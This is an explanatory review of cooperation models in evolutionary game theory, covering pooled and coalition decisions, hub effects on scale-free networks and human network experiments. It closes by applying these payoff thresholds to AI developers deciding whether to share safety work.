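Szabó and colleagues studied the first kind in 2010, on a square lattice with four neighbours per player. At each step, two random neighbours consider a randomly chosen pair of strategies, which may change the behaviour of both, one or neither. They compare their summed payoff now, P₁ + P₂, with the sum they would get after the change, P₁′ + P₂′, and accept with probability

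1/(1 + exp[(P₁ + P₂ − P₁′ − P₂′)/K]).

K is the noise level, as in noisy imitation. Nobody revises alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob are neighbours, everyone defects, and P is zero. If Alice switches to cooperation, she earns S from each of her four neighbours, and Bob earns T from her. Their total rises from zero to T + 4S, so they favour the change when

T + 4S > 0.

In the donation game, T is b and S is −c, so the condition becomes b > 4c. Pairs with a veto need the same ratio on this lattice, but for a different reason. With b = 5 and c = 1, Alice loses 4 points and Bob gains 5. The pair gains one point overall, but Alice would have vetoed the move if she could.

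Her loss of the veto matters most for stranded defectors, the players who profit from cooperators on every side and never agree to change. Under pooling they have no protection. In a donation game, a switch to cooperation changes the pair's total by b − 4c whatever the partner and the other neighbours are doing. The acceptance formula then gives the long-run share of cooperators exactly, as

1/(1 + exp[−(b − 4c)/K]).

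With c = 1 and K = 0.25, this is 2 percent at b = 3, 50 percent at b = 4 and 98 percent at b = 5. When pairs had a veto and players sometimes decided alone, raising the benefit further had no effect once b/c passed the threshold, and many defectors always remained.

### The chessboard

The simulations by Szabó and colleagues mostly used a different game, with R = 1, P = 0 and S at or slightly below zero. A lone cooperator among defectors then loses almost nothing and gives its partner T, so pairs readily start to cooperate. But at K = 0.25, once T exceeds about 1.41, the population settles into a checkerboard of alternating cooperators and defectors.

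When everyone cooperates, two neighbours earn 4 each, or 8 together. If one defects, it earns 4T and its partner earns 3, so their total rises when T is above 5/4. Without noise, the chessboard pattern appears at that point. At K = 0.25, noise breaks the pattern into small patches until T reaches 1.41. Each pair does best when its members differ from the players around them. This keeps the pattern from collapsing into general defection, because two defectors surrounded by other defectors together gain T if one of them switches to cooperating.

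Partners who pool their payoffs consider each other's payoffs but not anyone else's. At T = 1.5, the first defection raises the pair's total from 8 to 9 and lowers the payoff of each of the defector's three other neighbours by 1. On the finished chessboard, defectors earn 6 and cooperators earn 0, an average of 3, whereas everyone would earn 4 under full cooperation. The chessboard gives the population its highest total only if T + S is above 2R, which here means T above 2. When T is between 5/4 and 2, pairs that maximise their joint payoff leave the population worse off than full cooperation would, though far better off than if everyone defected.

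None of this happens in the donation game. A cooperator and a defector who meet earn b − c between them, which is always half the 2(b − c) that two cooperators earn. With b = 5 and c = 1, the average payoff would be 8 on a chessboard and 16 under full cooperation. A pair also has no reason to differ from its surroundings, because its gain from one more cooperator is b − 4c whatever its neighbours do.

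### Whose payoffs count

A cooperator on this lattice creates benefits worth 4b, but its pair counts only the b that goes to the partner. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, let players count the rest. One player revises at a time, and in each game it gives weight 1 − Q to its own payoff and Q to its neighbour's. In a donation game, cooperating then costs (1 − Q)c and adds Qb for every neighbour, so a player favours it when

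b/c > (1 − Q)/Q.

The number of neighbours does not affect this threshold. A player with Q = 1/3 needs a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 to cooperate, and one that weighs its own and its neighbour's payoffs equally needs only a benefit larger than the cost. Szabó and Szolnoki found that, with equal weights and little noise, the population reached whichever arrangement gave it the highest total payoff.

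They had also varied how many players' payoffs a decision counted and how many players changed strategy at once. The largest improvement came when each player gave all its neighbours' payoffs the same weight as its own. Joint moves therefore do not account for most of the improvement in these models.

The same arithmetic covers larger pooled groups. In a row of three players on the lattice, if the middle one cooperates, it loses 4c and the other two gain b each, so the group gains when b/c is above 2. With a veto, three players needed a ratio of 4. The table gives the ratios at which cooperation can begin among defectors.

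| Who decides, on a lattice with four neighbours | What they require | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One player | own gain | no ratio is enough |
| Two neighbours | neither loses | 4 |
| Two neighbours | their total rises | 4 |
| Three in a row | nobody loses | 4 |
| Three in a row | their total rises | 2 |
| One player, counting all four neighbours equally | the total for all five rises | 1 |

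The low thresholds depend on players who accept losses for others, and such players might not last among selfish ones. Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), in *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas*, let players choose their attitude along with their strategy. "Fraternal" players value each game at half the two players' combined payoff, while egoists count only their own. In much of the prisoner's dilemma, egoist defectors and fraternal cooperators ended up on alternate squares. With little noise, this pattern lasts as long as S is above −T. When S is lower, only defectors remain.

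Every donation game with b above c meets that condition, so half the players should keep cooperating. With b = 3 and c = 1, however, each of these fraternal players earns −4, while each egoist earns 12. The fraternal player keeps cooperating because it counts half the total payoff from its four games, which is 4, even though nobody shares any payoff with it. A player can therefore improve its position in the model just by changing which payoffs it counts. If survival depended on the payoffs players received, the fraternal players would have little chance, so the model is weak evidence that players who pool payoffs can protect themselves from exploitation.

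### Leaders, taxes and outsiders

A second line of work uses "coalition" differently, to mean a lasting group whose members can cooperate with each other while defecting against everyone else. In all the models described so far, a player had to treat every neighbour the same way.

Juan Burguillo-Rial introduced the best-known version in 2009, in *A memetic framework for describing and simulating spatial prisoner's dilemma with coalition formation*. It adapts a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which strong actors extract tribute from weaker ones. The 1,600 players sit on a 40 by 40 grid. Independent players mostly copy what the majority of their neighbours did last time, or learn from their own results. A player who earns the least in its neighbourhood joins the coalition of its most successful neighbour. The leader takes a share of each member's income and makes members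 cooperate with one another and defect against outsiders. Members can leave or switch coalitions, so a leader who taxes too heavily can lose them.

Players can gain from cooperating at a much lower b/c if they can choose whom to cooperate with. In a donation game, two neighbours who cooperate only with each other each lose c once and receive b once, so they gain whenever b/c is above 1, however many other neighbours they have. If they had to treat all their neighbours alike, they would need b/c to be above k, the number of neighbours each has. But cooperation within the coalition now depends on the leader's authority instead of a high b/c, because each member would earn more by defecting there too, and the model doesn't allow that.

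Under the joining rule, few cooperators stay independent. A cooperator next to a coalition gets the sucker's payoff from every member it meets, soon becomes the poorest player in the area, and therefore joins.

The model also penalises exploited cooperators according to the size of the coalition exploiting them, as Weerakoon points out in *Coalition Formation for Simulating and Analyzing Iterative Prisoner's Dilemma*. A large coalition can therefore hurt its neighbours until they join, which by Weerakoon's account helps it grow until it includes everyone.

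Weerakoon's version drops that penalty, replaces the tax with a one-time joining fee that is lower for larger coalitions, and lets 2,500 players learn from experience. Independent cooperators soon joined coalitions, and few or none remained except when neighbourhoods were smallest. Coalition membership grew with neighbourhood size, from 818 players at the smallest radius to 2,466 at the largest.

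### Cooperation inside and cooperation overall

Membership figures like these are a poor measure of how much a population cooperates. If players on a grid under the 2009 rules had four neighbours each and every two-by-two block were a separate coalition, everyone would belong to a coalition. But each member would have two neighbours inside its coalition and two outside, so it would cooperate in only half its games. The model uses the same payoffs as the general example in the first section (5, 3, 1 and 0). Before tax, and ignoring the penalties for facing a large coalition, each member would earn 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, compared with 12 under full cooperation and 4 under universal defection.

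The gap is wider when every player is linked to every other. If 32 such players split into four coalitions of eight, each cooperates with 7 of its 31 neighbours, or 23 percent. If they form two coalitions of sixteen, each cooperates with 15, or 48 percent. The share reaches 100 percent only when all 32 are in a single coalition.

Burguillo-Rial's grid avoided this problem because one coalition eventually absorbed nearly everyone and had few outsiders left to defect against. In Weerakoon's simulations, total payoff fell at first, then recovered as more players joined coalitions. Weerakoon attributes the initial fall to independent defectors. But the players never formed a single coalition. At the largest radius, 34 coalitions divided the grid, and the biggest had 228 members.

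Two coalitions that face each other would both gain by merging. In a donation game, each link between them would then give both players a payoff of b − c instead of zero. The rules make merging hard because players mostly move one at a time and a leader who merges gives up the income from leading.

In *Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks* (2011), Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues tested whether a single coalition would still form when players were not arranged on a grid. They ran the 2009 rules with 1,000 players on small-world networks, where most links are local and a few reach far across the population, and on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have far more links than other players. The payoffs in the table are what a typical member kept after tax, as a share of the payoff under full cooperation.

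| Rules | Network | Coalitions | Tax | Member's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | grid | one, given enough time | under 1% | about 99% |
| 2009 | small-world | about 60, unstable | about 44% | about 20% |
| 2009 | scale-free | one, with 18% of players outside | about 44% | about 50% |
| Revised | small-world | one, stable | about 2.5% | about 93% |

With these payoffs, mutual defection pays a third of what mutual cooperation does, so the members on small-world networks in the second row kept less than they would have earned if nobody had ever cooperated or paid tax. About 95 percent of players belonged to a coalition at any time, but even before tax they earned only about 36 percent of the maximum.

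Salazar and colleagues traced the fragmentation to one of the joining rules. A player with an average payoff rejoined a successful neighbour it had dealt with before, and on a network with many triangles this usually returned it to the coalition it had just left. Without the rule, one coalition formed and the tax fell to about 5 percent, because almost any player could become a leader and rival leaders undercut one another.

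Under the revised rules in the last row, members also decided among themselves how much tax they would tolerate and how likely they were to leave if the leader charged more. They settled on a low limit and about a 55 percent chance of leaving. On scale-free networks, the tax still stayed near 20 percent because few players had enough links to compete with a hub. When Salazar and colleagues removed the leader of an established coalition, its members scattered and then regrouped under a new leader, within 100 steps on scale-free networks and 600 on small-world ones.

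### Coalitions without leaders

Coalitions do not need leaders. *Fostering cooperation through dynamic coalition formation and partner switching* (Peleteiro, Burguillo and colleagues, 2013) models 400 players, some of whom own a resource. Players can adopt a policy of trading or of keeping what they have. Coalition members share their income equally and vote separately on how to treat one another and how to treat outsiders. No rule requires them to cooperate with either group.

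When fewer than a fifth of the players owned anything, about three quarters of coalition members traded with one another, but most refused to trade with outsiders. When ownership was more common, most traded with outsiders too. So forming coalitions doesn't inevitably lead to hostility toward outsiders, at least when there is enough to exchange. This may not carry over to the donation game, because a sale takes place only if the buyer values the resource more than the seller does, so both gain immediately, whereas a donor always loses by giving.

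Members earned more than under the leader-based rules, partly because they paid no tax. Letting players replace their worst neighbour raised payoffs further and produced fewer, larger coalitions. On small-world networks, the largest coalition had eight members when links were fixed and more than 200 when players changed them often.

Coalitions that share payoffs equally are vulnerable to free riders, who belong to a coalition but ignore its decisions. Free riders reduced the gains by 14 to 33 percent, depending on how many there were. Coalitions expelled them, but players in this model are anonymous, so an expelled free rider could join another coalition that didn't know its history.

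A later model by some of the same researchers deals with that kind of information. In Peleteiro, Burguillo and Chong's *Exploring Indirect Reciprocity in Complex Networks using Coalitions and Rewiring*, coalition members don't act together and only tell one another about reputations. Any of 400 players may meet any other in a donation game. Giving raises a player's score by one and refusing lowers it by one. Each player gives only to recipients whose score meets its own minimum. It knows the scores of its neighbours and fellow coalition members, and treats anyone it knows nothing about as having a score of zero. After each round, players copy the minimum of their most successful neighbour.

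Without coalitions, players ended up with requirements that prevented most giving, whether or not they could change neighbours. With coalitions and fixed links, cooperation took hold on scale-free networks but not on small-world ones, where in one run every player came to require a score of at least 2 before helping. Scores reset each round, so nobody in that population could ever qualify for help. When players could also replace a neighbour of poor reputation with a well-regarded member of their coalition, cooperation prevailed on both kinds of network, and a single coalition again grew to include everyone, though members joined without promising anything or giving up any choice.

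## Uneven networks and experiments with people

In the previous section's models, leaders could use the hubs of scale-free networks to charge high taxes. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that hubs can also help cooperation without leaders or coalitions. In their simulations, cooperators did much better on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The result depends on players copying whoever earns more, and several experiments have since tested whether people do that.

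### How a hub spreads cooperation

A player with more links plays more games, so its total payoff can be high even if its strategy is poor. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compares a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂, each with m defecting neighbours. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator earns N₁ − (1 − S)m and the defector earns (N₂ − m)T. In a prisoner's dilemma, the defector earns more if N₁ and N₂ are equal, but the cooperator can earn more if it has enough extra neighbours.

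In these models, a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their earnings. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, T is 1.5 and S is zero.

| Hub's strategy | Payoff when half its neighbours cooperate | Payoff once all its neighbours have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 20 |
| Defect | 15 | 0 |

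A neighbour with four links can earn at most 6, so in the first column both hubs attract imitators. As neighbours copy the hubs, the cooperating hub's payoff doubles and the defecting hub has no cooperators left to exploit. If the two hubs are linked, the defecting hub will eventually copy the cooperating one, and its followers will then switch too. *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) shows this in a simulation at T = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 updates per player, and the share of cooperators then rose sharply.

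Links between hubs help cooperators a good deal. Santos and Pacheco's networks grow one player at a time, and newcomers are more likely to link to players who already have many links. The oldest players become hubs and tend to be linked to one another. Santos and colleagues compared these networks with others that had the same distribution of links per player but were connected at random. Cooperators did well on both, but they dominated at every temptation up to 2 only on the grown networks, and only when S was not too far below zero.

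A negative S is a bigger obstacle than a high T because a cooperating hub can receive it on many links. In a donation game, a cooperating hub earns k(fb − c), where k is its number of neighbours and f is the share of them who cooperate. At b = 3 and c = 1, a hub with 20 neighbours earns 10 if half of them cooperate but loses 5 if only a quarter do. Nobody would copy a hub that was losing, so a cooperating hub needs a fair number of cooperating neighbours before its links become an advantage.

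Hubs help cooperation when players imitate their neighbours, because their many links make them influential, but they hinder it when players decide jointly and work out what is best for them. A hub with 20 neighbours would agree to cooperate with a single partner only if b/c were above 20. If b/c were 3, it would need at least seven of its neighbours in the coalition.

### When links are not free

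The hub has an advantage because players add up the payoffs from all their links. If they compare their average payoff per link instead, the cooperating hub in the first column of the table scores 0.5. A defector with one cooperating neighbour out of two scores 0.75, so it has no reason to copy the hub.

Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from total to average payoffs by giving a player with total payoff P and k links the score αP + (1 − α)P/k. Cooperators dominated at all temptations between 1 and 2 when the score was the total (α = 1), but practically died out above 1.2 when it was the average (α = 0), much as they do on regular networks. Hubs mostly kept cooperating until α was almost zero, but they switched strategy more and more often as α fell, so they couldn't keep the neighbours who copied them cooperating.

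*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) studies populations where cooperators start out rare. It finds that adding links reduces cooperation when players compare total payoffs and increases it when they compare average payoffs. The choice of measure therefore affects cooperation most on sparse networks.

A cost for each link has a similar effect to averaging. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracts a cost h from each player's payoff for every game, whatever the outcome. In simulations of 5,000 players with an average of eight neighbours each, the scale-free network kept its advantage when h was below 0.24. At h = 0.3, it had more cooperators than a random regular network only for temptations up to 1.4. That limit fell to 1.1 at h = 0.6, and the advantage was gone at h = 1.

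At h = 0.6, the cooperating hub with ten cooperating neighbours earns 10 − 12 = −2, while a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour out of two earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Well-connected players now earn less, so they copy the others. On a regular network, h makes no difference because it lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount. Setting P to zero is then only a convenient choice of scale, but on an uneven network it determines whether having many links helps or hurts a player. Masuda suggests that costly participation may be the realistic case in environmental problems and political conflicts, where players often have to take part and can hope at best for the least bad outcome.

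These objections apply to players who compare themselves with a single neighbour. Under death-birth updating, the threshold for linked stars was below their average number of neighbours, even though payoffs were averaged rather than added up. So uneven networks can still favour cooperation when payoffs are averaged, depending on the update rule and how the hubs are connected.

### How people change their strategies

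*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) examined how 400 biology students revised their strategies. Each group of 16 played 25 rounds on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined. The payoffs were T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0 euro cents, which is a donation game with b = 30 and c = 10, with 10 cents added to every payoff. In 15 groups the students kept the same four neighbours. In the other ten, the experimenters moved everyone to a new position after each round.

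Cooperation began at about 70 percent and fell in much the same way whether or not people kept the same neighbours. The difference was not significant, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

At the start, 62 percent of decisions matched what a player who imitates the best neighbour would do, and that share rose slowly. Many of the other decisions appeared to be spontaneous switches. Students who had cooperated alongside four cooperating neighbours defected in the next round 28 percent of the time, though this happened in only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. When Traulsen and colleagues added that much random choice to simulated imitators, the results were almost identical whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

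The coalition models assume that players choose their best response, but that assumption fits no better. Most of the surrounded cooperators in this experiment kept cooperating, and a quarter of the surrounded defectors tried cooperating without any agreement.

Even the 62 percent figure probably exaggerates how much the students copied success. Defection was nearly always the best-paid strategy in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying success. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) checked this by randomly reassigning neighbours in the data while keeping each student's actions the same. The real data showed only slightly more imitation than the scrambled data.

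The closest human counterpart to Nowak and May's model is an experiment in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010). They placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each and paid 7 cents for mutual cooperation, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. That makes T about 1.43 when R is 1, low enough for blocks of cooperators to expand along straight boundaries if everyone copies their highest-scoring neighbour. In simulations of players who follow this rule on the same lattice, cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100 percent.

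When people played with fixed neighbours, cooperation began above 50 percent and fell to roughly 20 percent within about 25 rounds. It then stayed near 20 percent for 60 rounds in which players changed positions each round. When the experimenters fixed the neighbours again, cooperation restarted at 32 percent and declined once more. Players appeared to imitate others no more often than chance would produce, and none reported copying their most successful neighbour.

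Grujić and colleagues describe most players as "moody" conditional cooperators. After cooperating, these players were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had done so. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and were sometimes less likely to. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players fitted this description and 41 defected always or most of the time. By the last part, the number of moody conditional cooperators had fallen to 91 and the number of defectors had risen to 69.

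It is unclear whether these players were returning favours. They behaved very differently when their neighbours changed every round, which suggests they were. But in the data from the 400 students, the 2012 reanalysis found the same moody pattern whether or not neighbours changed.

### Testing the hubs

In the simulations, others copy a hub because its payoff is high. A hub has no special influence on players who respond to what their neighbours do but ignore what those neighbours earn. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the effect of hubs with more than 1,200 participants. 625 of them played on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and the others on an uneven network with hubs.

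*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalyses the data, reports that cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, falling from about 60 percent to about 35 percent. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and that they ignored their neighbours' payoffs. They concluded that population structure does little to promote or inhibit cooperation among humans.

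This experiment used one very large group on each network, but the shape of the network has also mattered little in experiments with smaller groups. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people contribute to local common pools on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random regular network. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the networks. But *Collaboration in Social Networks* (Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin, 2011) cites other contribution experiments in which well-connected groups maintained cooperation more easily than sparse ones, and the central players in star-shaped groups contributed more than the others.

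If people don't copy successful neighbours, some other rule must produce the moody pattern. In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), only reinforcement learning reproduced the experimental behaviour. Players who learn this way repeat actions that have worked well for them, so a neighbour's success doesn't directly affect them.

### Stable cooperation above the threshold

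In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues proposed instead that the results were negative because most of the experiments had used payoffs and networks for which the theory predicted that cooperation would fail. They tested the condition b/c > k directly, with players on a ring who could see their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

Their first experiment had 109 students in groups of about eight, playing 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation stayed high, with no significant decline, when players kept the same neighbours. It fell when the experimenters shuffled positions every round, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than in the groups with fixed neighbours.

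The second experiment had 1,163 online participants in groups of about 24. It tested each combination of 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k) with benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6, for 15 rounds. Cooperation levelled off in the second half when b/c exceeded k. Otherwise it kept falling and was significantly lower by the final round. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c exceeded k. As in the first experiment, shuffling the players made cooperation decline, even when b/c exceeded k.

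To compare earlier experiments, Rand and colleagues use a version of the condition for payoffs that no single b and c can describe. It replaces b/c with

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in a donation game. With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 cents, it is 17/3, or 5.67.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Above the threshold? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
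| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | no | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | no | fell to about 20% |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | no | network shape had no significant effect |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | yes | fell to about 35% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | yes, using the average | fell to about 35% |
| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | in three of nine combinations | stable only in those three |

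The threshold accounts for the first three rows but not for the largest experiment. Rand and colleagues point out that this experiment had only one group per network and that its participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. They raise a similar point about an earlier study by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel, which found no stable cooperation with b/c = 5 and k = 4. Its participants did not know the payoffs and had to learn them by trial and error.

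Experimentation matters because one unprovoked defection can break up a cluster. In the second experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours still defected 5.1 percent of the time above the threshold and 14.1 percent at or below it. They calculate that a 5.1 percent rate raises the required ratio from 2 to 3.35 for players with two neighbours, and from 4 to 4.99 for players with four. The lattice of 625 students had a ratio of 5.67, so a somewhat higher rate of experimentation there could explain why cooperation declined. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. For the uneven network, the average number of neighbours gives only a rough estimate of the threshold, since the exact threshold on irregular networks is often higher.

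The ring experiments fit the evolutionary theory less closely than their match with b/c > k suggests. For 24 players with four neighbours each, the finite-population formula for death-birth updating gives a threshold of 5.5, before allowing for any experimentation by players. With experimentation, a ratio of 6 may not have been enough. The theory also concerns a lone cooperator's chance of taking over under weak selection, whereas the experiments tested whether players would keep cooperating when about half of them did so from the start. In the second experiment, "stable" means no significant decline over the last seven rounds.

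People could have other reasons to cooperate above this threshold. Rand and colleagues note that a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − kc, which is positive exactly when b/c exceeds k. Someone willing to cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off than universal defection would therefore need only one cooperating neighbour. Two defectors deciding whether to cooperate as a pair make the same calculation.

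Dall'Asta and colleagues derive the same condition for patient players who look ahead. In a donation game, a player with k neighbours saves kc per round by defecting, but loses b for each neighbour who stops cooperating in response. If b/c is above k, the threat of retaliation from one partner is enough to sustain cooperation. If b/c is between k/2 and k, each cooperator needs two partners who would retaliate, so cooperation requires closed loops of players. These partners keep cooperating without a binding agreement because they would lose more later by defecting than they would gain now. When c is high, the arrangements are fragile, and one defection can make cooperation collapse across the network.

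Reinforcement learning can also make players cooperate more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. In simulations for *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players who learned only from their own payoffs showed this difference when b/c was 6 and k was 2, but not when b/c was 2. The experiments by Rand and colleagues are good evidence that a fixed network can sustain human cooperation when b/c is high enough for the number of neighbours, but they can't show that imitation is the cause.

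Cooperation may last at lower benefit-to-cost ratios when people can change their neighbours. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) used a ratio of 2 on networks averaging 3.25 neighbours per player. Cooperation declined when links were fixed or rarely changed, but it stayed high when players could change them often. Players dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. At any ratio above 1, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate is better off than if everyone defected.

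### Talking before choosing

The participants in these network experiments chose their strategies alone. The closest evidence on joint decisions comes from experiments in which players can talk or exchange messages before they choose. Angus and Newton rely on the psychologist Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of research going back to Morton Deutsch. They take it as strong evidence that people use communication to choose their strategies together, and that this leads to much more cooperation.

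The finding supports one assumption of the coalition models, that people will look for a joint choice when they can. Unlike the agreements in the models, agreements people reach by talking are not binding, so a player who cares only about money would still defect in a one-time dilemma. If cooperation rises anyway, that suggests some people keep agreements they could profit from breaking.

Talk can raise cooperation for reasons unrelated to a joint choice. It may remind people of a shared norm, make them like one another or help them guess who is trustworthy. A higher rate of cooperation after a conversation does not show which of these happened. Letting a whole group talk also does not test how the network affects cooperation. Such a group resembles a coalition of everyone, so we can learn little from it about a pair whose other neighbours are outside the conversation.

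A direct test would put people on a ring and let random pairs of neighbours confer before some rounds. Their agreements would be binding for that round in some sessions and unenforced in others. Under the pair model, binding agreements should produce cooperation at b/c = 3 but not at 1.5. Comparing the two kinds of session at b/c = 3 would show how much of the benefit depends on enforcement.

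## What game developers play when they share safety work

Experimenters can set a game's payoffs and tell the players what they are, but nobody does this for the companies that build AI models. Before applying any threshold from the earlier sections to these companies, we have to ask whether sharing safety work is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on what they share and what they get for it.

### What developers can share

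Safety work is research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways for leading developers to collaborate on it, from exchanging incident reports to pooling computing power. The table shows who bears the burden and who benefits for four kinds of sharing.

| What a developer shares | Who bears the cost | Who benefits | Can the developer exclude outsiders? |
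|---|---|---|---|
| A published method | the author, once | every developer that can use it | no |
| An incident or vulnerability report | the reporting developer, partly through embarrassment or legal exposure | developers with similar systems, and their users | yes, if the report stays within a group |
| A test of another developer's model | the tester, for each model, and the other developer, by giving access | mainly the other developer | yes |
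| A common standard | those who write it and each developer that adopts it | adopters and their customers, more so as adoption spreads | only if the standard is closed |

Testing comes closest to the donation game, because a developer that tests four rivals' models does the work four times. A developer that publishes a method has usually done the research already, so it gives up only the time to write the method up and any advantage from keeping it secret.

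### Three possible games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to share. Sharing lowers the sharer's payoff by 1 and raises the other developer's by 3. If nothing else affects their payoffs, this is the donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1. The entries are one developer's payoffs.

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | −1 |
| Withhold | 3 | 0 |

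Withholding gives a developer a payoff 1 higher in both columns. But a developer may gain from its own disclosure. Outside researchers may find mistakes in a method it publishes, and customers may trust the developer more. If one company's accident would bring strict regulation on every developer, helping a rival avoid accidents also protects the helper. Suppose these gains are worth 2.

| Sharing always pays | The other shares | The other withholds |
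|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 1 |
| Withhold | 3 | 0 |

Each developer would now share even if it expected nothing in return. In the next table, developers get the extra 2 only if both share. A common safety test might work this way, because nobody can compare two models' results unless both developers use the test.

| Stag hunt | The other shares | The other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | −1 |
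| Withhold | 3 | 0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer does best by doing whatever the other does, whether that is sharing or withholding. With these payoffs, a developer should share if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to share.

Let C be the cost of sharing, s the sharer's own gain, and m the additional gain when both share. Sharing changes a developer's payoff by s − C if the other withholds and by s + m − C if the other shares. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if both amounts are negative but both developers would still do better if both shared than if both withheld. Neither amount depends on the work's value to the other developer, so showing that safety work is very useful to others does not show that anyone will share it.

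Excluding outsiders can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If two developers show incident reports only to those who contribute their own, a developer that withholds gets 0 instead of 3. Sharing is then the better choice if the chance that the other developer shares is above one-third. If an intermediary releases the reports only once it has both, neither developer risks sharing alone.

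A joint decision to cooperate also lasts longer in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the pair model on the ring, a player who had agreed to cooperate defected as soon as it decided alone. In a stag hunt, two developers who have agreed to share need no binding agreement, because each would lose if it alone stopped sharing.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models act in strategic dilemmas, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) link races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. They link standard-setting to coordination games, including one in which each side prefers a different standard. They also had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six classic games, and each risk fitted three of them on average. That number is partly a result of the instructions, which encouraged multiple matches. Still, a verbal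 description of a situation often doesn't determine which game applies.

### One cost, many readers

In the donation game, a cooperator with k neighbours gives up c for each of them. A developer that publishes a method gives up C once, and each neighbour that uses the method gets the full benefit b. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) studies both kinds of good on networks, and gives scientific methods and open-source software as examples of the kind whose producer gives up C only once.

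If everyone has k neighbours, publishing is equivalent to a donation game with c = C/k, so we can divide the thresholds from earlier sections by k.

| Network | Who or what decides | Donation game: b/c must exceed | Publishing: b/C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, k neighbours each | death-birth updating | k | 1 |
| 100 players, 4 neighbours each | death-birth updating | 4.26 | 1.07 |
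| 10 players, 4 neighbours each | death-birth updating | 16 | 4 |
| 10 players, all linked | death-birth updating | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough |
| 10 players, all linked | a pair with a veto each | 9 | 1 |
| 10 players, all linked | five players with a veto each | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Two developers who decide together will both publish if b exceeds C, no matter how many others read their work. Dense networks made agreement harder in the coalition models because each link added a cost, and publishing removes that obstacle. But either developer would still save C by withholding its work while the other publishes, so in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement is as fragile as before.

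A fixed cost does not help cooperation under death-birth updating when all ten players are linked. McAvoy and colleagues show that, for every network and update rule they cover, whether any benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough depends only on who receives the benefits. The costs determine how high the ratio must be.

On uneven networks, the two goods differ by more than a change of scale. McAvoy and colleagues calculated thresholds for a network of 379 scientists linked by co-authorship, using the version of imitation in which a player's own strategy competes with its neighbours'. Selection favoured cooperation in the donation game when the benefit-to-cost ratio was above 7.21, but favoured publishing when it was above 0.85. Publishing can be favoured even when each reader gains less than the author's cost, because well-connected authors have many readers. At a ratio of 0.85, a scientist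 with one co-author would lose 1 and gain 0.85 if everyone published, and so would be worse off than if no one did.

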